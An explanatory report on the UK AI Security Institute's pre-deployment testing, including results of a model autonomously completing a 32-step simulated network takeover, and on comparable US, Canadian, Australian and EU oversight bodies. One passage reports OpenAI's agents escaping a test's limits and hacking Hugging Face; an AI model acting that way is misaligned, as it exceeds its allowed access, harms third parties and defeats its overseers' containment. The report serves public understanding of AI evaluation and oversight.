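AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level challenges. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. But short challenges were no longer enough, because a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over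 requires 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and AISI expected that a higher limit would have improved the results.

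The network was an easy target because it had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the exercise began with the attacker already inside. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

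AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which succeeded where the earlier one had failed. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the AI Security Institute published the following month, reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. A result can therefore go out of date without a new product being released.

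AISI's tests were also becoming too easy. In 2024 its testers were helping a model through apprentice-level problems. AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability, and in February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a small token allowance, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was and needed harder problems.

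### What happens to the findings

AISI published its Mythos results soon after Anthropic announced the model, but it has often published no results from its tests. Ilott and Leung wrote that the results often contain sensitive material, and AISI has also cited companies' intellectual property. Both reasons are plausible, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help an attacker. But withholding results makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether the testing works. AISI partly addressed this problem in December 2025 with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of two years of tests, although a summary of trends doesn't show what a company did about a particular finding.

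AISI responds that companies act on its findings. One of its computer scientists told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us", and the newspaper reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, citing DSIT's annual report. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings also help companies decide how to release their models.

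Most of this information comes from AISI or the ministry responsible for it. Anthropic's confirmation, reported by Ticong, that AISI's findings informed changes to its defences is stronger evidence, though Anthropic too gains from appearing responsive. It is reasonable to believe that AISI's testers have made safeguards harder to break. Nobody in these accounts names a release that a company delayed or cancelled because of AISI, but the records are closed, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether this has happened.

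### Parliament and the voluntary system

Irving acknowledged to TIME in early 2025 that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and said this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but access was still voluntary two years later.

On 20 May 2026 an MP asked Narayan, the AI minister, whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that he began with the rules that already apply where people use AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, neither of which concerns testing models before release. He was more direct with another MP that day, telling her that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Mythos, according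 to the same record. On 8 July he told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI was already getting early access to the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Eight weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Drawing on the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

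On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about a different failure, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also objected that Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, was staying on as chair of ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but none seems to have appeared.

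Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That might also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but AISI had tested the previous Mythos model despite American restrictions on it, and neither government nor company has confirmed a connection. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

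Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that an institute built around early access was under threat because it depended on the companies' goodwill. A statute would deal with a company that preferred not to cooperate. It would help less if the White House asked an American developer not to cooperate, because the developer would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and Britain's main sanction would be to keep the model off its own market.

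## How other governments adopted or changed the model

In May 2026 The New York Times described AISI's work as a "blueprint" for other governments. It listed seven countries besides the United States with similar institutes: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Even institutes that now share tests and staff may have separate origins, because many governments had their own reasons to examine AI after ChatGPT appeared. Britain's influence on the United States is the hardest to judge, because the US announced its institute at the same summit where Britain launched AISI.

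### British influence on the American institute

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made the announcement. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed Britain's new institute and immediately said that the US would create "its own AI Safety Institute". She also promised a formal partnership between the two. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) listed the US institute among the announcements Kamala Harris was making as part of her trip to Britain. The summit evidently affected the timing, and the shared name is probably not a coincidence.

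The US institute's work came from American policy. That week Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties, and the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would help carry them out. It would also apply the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST, the department's standards agency, had published before Britain had a taskforce. In July, American companies had promised the White House that they would "red-team" their models, or attack them to find weaknesses. One of the institute's first tasks, setting standards for authenticating AI-generated content, was not among AISI's functions.

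Britain therefore probably influenced the name and the date more than the substance. This is an inference, because American officials did not mention Rajkumar or say whose idea the institute was in their statements, and they must have talked with British officials before the summit.

The case for British influence is stronger later on. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, and that these had "some similarities" to the British approach. By then American officials could look at more than two years of AISI's testing, although they also had testing of their own.

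### A standards agency with signed agreements

Britain built a new team inside a ministry and let it operate like a start-up. The United States put its institute inside NIST, which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years and was used to working with industry. The new institute came with a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits. The institute's job was to produce guidelines and standards as well as test results.

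Neither institute was a regulator. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, defended this in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. She said frontier models were so new that her staff had to be "nimble" and focus on research. Other agencies already had powers over particular uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions.

The American institute arranged access to models later than AISI did, but got more in writing. AISI relied at first on the promise of access Sunak had obtained in May 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary, and NIST mentioned no penalty for withholding a model.

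### CAISI and its second new name

In June 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office that January, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in those made by adversaries, and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

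AISI had also dropped "safety" from its name four months earlier. But the two designs differ most in the duty to protect a national industry from other countries' regulations, which has no equivalent in AISI's founding paper.

CAISI continued and expanded the testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its older agreements to match its new instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. Britain's 2023 deal had kept classified material out of the tests, so the American agreements were more useful in this respect.

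Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, roughly an eighth of what AISI gets. CAISI also had no founding statute, so a commerce secretary could reshape it by announcement, as Lutnick had. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. A committee vote is an early stage in Congress, and the centre's budget was still $10 million in November.

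It has also struggled to keep a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the centre studies only systems far beyond human ability. The list of duties on NIST's page for CAISSI is almost identical to the 2025 list, with "AI" replaced by "SI".

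A change in who directs the staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said two former officials had told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. Britain had decided in July on a similar move for AISI, which involved much the same trade-off.

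The Associated Press also slightly overstated the case when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In December, NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task. Members of Congress had asked more specifically in August about the disappearance of reports on how safely particular systems performed. The centre did publish assessments in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. American companies' unreleased models are harder to report on for reasons of secrecy, which AISI also cites.

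With so few resources, the centre has relied on outside help to build tests. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI, which makes AI evaluations, released a test called DualChem on chemistry, a subject the government chose. Scale's experts wrote 600 questions about processes that could make either a useful substance or a dangerous one, and Scale kept the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 leading models typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

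This is an alternative to the British approach of employing the people who build the tests, and it is probably quicker for a centre with $10 million. Scale's head of policy said that government must still analyse the results and make the decisions. He also offered to build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, which would suit both a small agency and Scale's business.

### How the institutes cooperate

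Raimondo and Donelan signed the partnership promised at Bletchley in April 2024, while Rajkumar was still working for Donelan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* listed plans to align scientific methods, exchange information about what models can do, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* added that the institutes would share access to models. That autumn, the institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, which went further than the American text had promised.

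The memorandum made it easier for the two institutes to work together, but they remained separate organisations with their own priorities, and it could not oblige a company to give either of them access. When the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said it would work closely with AISI on the feedback it gave the companies. The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names, and NIST's news pages list another joint exercise under the newer names. It did not prevent the dispute of autumn 2026 over AISI's access to the newest American models.

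At the signing, Raimondo predicted that agreements like this one would grow into a global network (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). Later that year, governments set one up, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* after a meeting in San Diego.

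The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but are not members, and Kenya is a member but isn't on The New York Times' list of countries with such institutes. Membership is therefore poor evidence that a country has built something like AISI.

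The network works mostly on testing methods. Two laboratories can give the same model different scores if they prompt it differently or allow it different numbers of attempts, so the members try to agree on how to run and report such tests. They have published a list of good practices and open questions, and in 2026 they met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. Britain also makes arrangements with individual countries. In June 2026 it issued a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany, which belongs to the network only through the EU.

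### Canada and Australia

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Part of its research runs through CIFAR, an organisation that funds academics, and part through the National Research Council, which carries out projects for the government. The Canadian design resembles AISI's grants to outside researchers more than its large in-house team of testers. This was a sensible place to begin because Canada already had strong university groups, including Mila, where Rajkumar had worked.

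The evidence of direct British influence is stronger for Australia. Leung went there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others. She had an interest in the visit's success, and Australia might have opened an institute without it. In May 2026 AISI announced a closer partnership with the Australian institute. Australia adopted the idea that a government should be able to examine advanced models itself, but its institute is in its first year and can't yet have much of a record.

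Neither country could simply copy AISI's access to the companies. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Canada's institute was more than a year old by then and belonged to the same network. AISI had an advantage because it had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and a company has more reason to admit testers who have already found flaws it could fix. A new institute can hire researchers and award grants as soon as it has the money, but to get this access it has to earn companies' trust, or its government has to pass a law requiring them to grant it.

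The Mythos results made other governments curious. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that she wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada so that the United States and China would not shape the technology alone. But Kendall was promoting her own department's institute, and other countries' interest in learning from AISI does not show that they wanted to build a similar one.

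### Rajkumar and the European code

After leaving the British government in August 2024, Rajkumar worked on a different way of overseeing the same companies, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and Rajkumar became a vice-chair of the working group on reducing the most serious risks. The group's chair was Bengio, who had sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes Rajkumar as "leading the drafting" of the code, but he shared that job with the other chairs and vice-chairs, and companies and outside groups commented on successive drafts. No public record links him to a particular clause.

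The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters had between five and fifteen companies in mind, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

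Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first writes a framework explaining how it will judge and reduce these risks. Before putting a model on the European market, it must identify the risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It reports these steps to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules. The framework must also say whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects the decision to go ahead.

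Under the chapter, the company is expected to supplement its own tests with tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process. The other is for a company that looked early for suitable evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company appoints the evaluators, whereas in Britain a government team does the testing.

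Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply to a company whether or not it signs, and a developer that ignored them would break EU law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. In Britain, by contrast, Anthropic broke no law when it launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests.

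Europe had the law but too few staff. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a joint statement asking the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruited. They cited AISI as an example, noting that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They praised its higher pay, faster hiring and in-house headhunters, who had travelled to California to approach candidates. They warned that without similar changes, many of the best people would go to London instead of Brussels.

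Because of his position, Rajkumar is one of the people the statement represents, but it names no individuals, including whoever wrote the passage on AISI. Rajkumar may have written it, since he knew the institute from the inside, or a colleague may have. Either way, the group's praise was not wholly independent, because he had helped set AISI up.

The joint statement is also the nearest thing to a comment from Rajkumar on how other governments should build such bodies. No remark in his own name about the American, Canadian or Australian institute has been found, although he could easily have made one at a conference or on a panel. He attended a meeting on AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025, where the participant list gave his affiliation as Cambridge. The Oxford biography, which dates from before the code was finished, calls him a visiting fellow at Oxford and a PhD candidate at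 Cambridge. His post in late 2026 is unknown.
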